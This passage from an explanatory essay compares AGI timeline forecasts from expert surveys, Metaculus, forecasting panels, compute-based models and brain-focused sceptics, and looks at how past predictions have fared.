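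The questions asked just before the occupation question may explain part of the gap. AI Impacts first asks about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then asks respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. The researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large.

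Newspapers mostly reported the earlier date, 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 answers to both questions and gives a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The pooled median is a fairer headline figure than 2047, but it averages two contradictory answers.

The results also depend on who answers. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Its researchers think the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a possible bias towards people who chose the field because they were optimistic about it. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the method is more robust than critics think. She may be right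 about the sampling, but a perfect sample wouldn't remove the contradiction between the two dates.

Definitions don't fully explain the differences between forecasts, either. The task question produced an earlier date than the Forecasting Research Institute's question, 2042 against 2050, even though researchers answered it when AI was much weaker. Its definition should have led to a later date, because it includes physical work such as plumbing, which the Institute leaves out. The two groups must disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about how hard it will be to persuade a panel.

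### Metaculus's tests

The easier Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system to hold a convincing conversation, work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American school exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. Its training data must include fewer than ten of the exams. A model trained on much of the public web has probably seen more, so the question could stay open for reasons largely unrelated to intelligence.

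*When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the stricter question on another site, sets four tests. The first is a two-hour conversation by text, images and audio in which judges try hard to expose the machine. The others cover robotics, broad knowledge and programming. In the robotics test, a robot has to assemble a complicated model car, which a cognitive definition of AGI wouldn't require. None of the four tests directly measures learning over months.

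The median forecasts on two Metaculus questions have moved a good deal. In December 2024, the median was 11 December 2026 for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and January 2032 for *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 | 5 years 1 month |
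| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

Forecasters now expect the easy milestone nine months later than before and the hard one fourteen months earlier. The middle half of the latest forecasts for general AI still runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

Metaculus forecasters also estimate how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will arrive. Their median in October 2026 was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, which is ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians from different groups need not be consistent, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, but the mismatch is a reason not to quote Metaculus dates to the nearest month.

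### What goes into the estimates

In its 2023 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked researchers how much slower AI would have advanced with less of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, cheaper computing, larger datasets, funding and better algorithms. Brain research wasn't on the list, so a respondent who thought it important could only have counted it under algorithms.

Brain science had a much larger place ten years earlier. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey they carried out in 2012 and 2013, before modern language models. They asked 170 respondents to choose, from a list, one or more research approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science was chosen by 48%, algorithms from computational neuroscience by 42%, and artificial neural networks by 40%. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of human-level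 AI between 2040 and 2050. Several of today's medians are in the same decade, although researchers' ideas about how AGI will arrive have changed greatly.

Most forecasts that use explicit models include no variable for neuroscience. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, extrapolates the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can finish, then estimates how much automated programmers would speed up AI research. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI taking over programming in 2027. In December 2025 the group moved this to around the early 2030s, and in April 2026 it moved its dates earlier, but neither change was due to a discovery in neuroscience.

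Epoch AI built a model similar to Cotra's biological anchors but without the biology. It estimates how much computing is needed to train an AI system whose long documents are indistinguishable from human ones. The estimate is based on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computing used in training and a system's errors. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the default settings gave a median arrival year of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050. Epoch described these settings as extrapolations of past trends, not its staff's considered view.

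Metaculus users can list factors that should change a forecast. In October 2025, the factors listed for the easier question included war over Taiwan, delays in connecting data centres to the grid, export controls on chips, and AI agents reliably completing chains of more than 50 steps. None concerned the brain, but this is weak evidence because one of the most popular factors was a joke about an AI attending art school in Vienna. More direct evidence is that 92 forecasters gave a median chance of 0.5% that someone will upload a human mind before AGI arrives.

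An expert survey can still reflect what its respondents know about neuroscience, but a new theory of how synapses learn would not change any input to the AI Futures or Epoch models. Someone who accepts the sceptic's second premise should conclude that these models leave out the most important factor. This omission doesn't refute the premise, because forecasters who assume that AI can advance without brain science will naturally leave it out of their models.

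Many researchers think something important is missing. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in the first nine days of October. Just over 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% said it required a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the researchers must have thought both that AGI required a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years. The sample is small, but it shows that researchers who think an idea is missing don't necessarily expect AGI to be far off.

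### Automated programming would come earlier

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The same experts gave 2050 for AGI, so they expect it to take about twenty years to get from AI that can do a programmer's day of work to AI that can do nearly all human work.

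Some gap makes sense, because a program is much easier to check than a year of teaching or a manager's decision. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked beyond programming to more than 6,000 text-based work tasks that language models could plausibly do, and had experienced workers rate the results. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% by the autumn of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will complete most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

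That forecast refers to work of "minimally sufficient quality", whereas the institute's definition of AGI requires work better than that of nine professionals in ten. A job also combines many tasks. If a project has 20 steps and nobody catches a failure, a system that succeeds at each step 88% of the time finishes 8% of projects, and one that succeeds 97% of the time finishes 54%. A system that notices its own mistakes would do much better. Mertens and colleagues also cover only text.

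The AI companies' targets concern an even narrower job. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of March 2028 for a true automated AI researcher. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the leading companies are already close to handing over the *execution* of AI research, which includes writing code, preparing training data and scoring models' answers. In November 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company merged. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour.

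The last figure measures how much agents are used rather than how much they produce, since an agent's workday may produce much less or much more than a person's. A company could also have agents carry out all its work and still depend on people to decide what is worth doing. OpenAI could meet its 2028 target with a machine that has no knowledge of how to run a school, and it would be a mistake to count that machine as AGI.

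Experts disagree about whether such a machine would soon lead to AGI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers largely agreed that AI would get better at programming and mathematics and eventually develop AI by itself, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers about what would follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting specialists and 8% among superforecasters. Those odds probably explain some of the panel's twenty-year gap, because a forecaster who expected automated research to speed up progress that much would put the two dates closer together.

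### People who reason from minds and brains

Researchers who compare machines with animals and children are less willing to name a year. Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. He was therefore expecting it no earlier than 2034, but he didn't give a likely date.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades, makes bets about what AI won't achieve by a given date. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2029, and proposed five tests, which included following the plot of a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI wouldn't be able to do eight of ten harder tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus could be right both times even if AGI arrives in 2030.

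In June 2025, Steven Byrnes wrote that brain-like AGI would probably take 5 to 25 years, which puts it between 2030 and 2050, though he added that nobody really knows. His range includes the Metaculus median for general AI at one end and the forecast from the institute's experts at the other, even though he rejects the assumption behind many early forecasts that language models will lead to AGI.

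Jeff Hawkins, a handheld-computer entrepreneur turned brain theorist, argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that the cortex consists of many thousands of small columns, that each learns its own models of objects, and that they reach a common view by something like voting. He thinks truly intelligent machines will have to work on similar principles. His argument is about what such a machine needs, so using it to estimate a date would also require guessing how soon someone will build one.

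The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the most specific and most pessimistic of the group. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions that he promised to score every year until 2050. He predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog would arrive in 2048, and that one that understands people as a six-year-old does would not come before 2050. Later that year, Martin Ford asked 23 prominent AI figures for his book *Architects of Intelligence* in what year the chance of AGI would reach 50 percent. Eighteen answered, and their average was 2099. Brooks gave the latest date, 2200.

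Geoffrey Hinton is one of the few experts whose forecast visibly changed because of a comparison with the brain, which led him to expect human-level AI sooner. He spent much of his career trying to work out how the brain learns, and long assumed that human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away. In 2023 he changed this to 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He had noticed that the best language models had about a hundredth as many connections as a brain but seemed to know far more than any one person, and he suspected that backpropagation might be a better learning method than whatever the brain uses.

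### How past forecasts have done

Early optimistic forecasts did badly. The machine Good predicted didn't arrive by 2000, and the period Vinge gave ends in 2030. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that in over a third of them, the expected date was roughly 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. A date that far ahead is close enough to be exciting, but the forecaster may have retired by the time it arrives.

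Recent sceptics have also forecast badly, at least on questions with a clear result. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The institute's panel may be underestimating progress again. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest software task AI could finish with 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. In early May, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

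These misses make the panel's estimate of 2050 look somewhat late, but we can't infer from them how late. A forecaster who was wrong about olympiad mathematics may have been right that judgement and long-term learning are harder. The misses also aren't independent, because many of them stem from the same surprise, which is how well training on checkable problems works. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a single median doesn't show how much the experts disagree or how unsure each of them is.

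The shifting dates in the AI Impacts surveys are another reason for caution. The median date for the task question was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Over eight years, the time remaining until the median date fell from 45 years to 18. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero in about 2030. This calculation extrapolates survey answers rather than progress in AI, but anyone who expects the next survey to give an earlier date has a reason to distrust the latest one. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. It concluded that expert opinion neither establishes nor rules out AGI before 2030.

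Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 looks much less eccentric now that other forecasts have moved earlier. In Ford's book it was the earliest date anyone gave, seventy years before the average. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI existed. The Metaculus median for general AI is now only ten months past the end of 2029. The institute's experts are still far from agreeing with Kurzweil, since their answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039.

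Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor will settle part of the question by the end of 2029. Three judges will each spend two hours questioning a computer and two hours with each of three people, and the computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. If it succeeds, Kurzweil will have been right about a date he set thirty years earlier, but less right about the reasons. He was counting on reverse-engineering the brain, which contributed very little to the systems that have made that date plausible.
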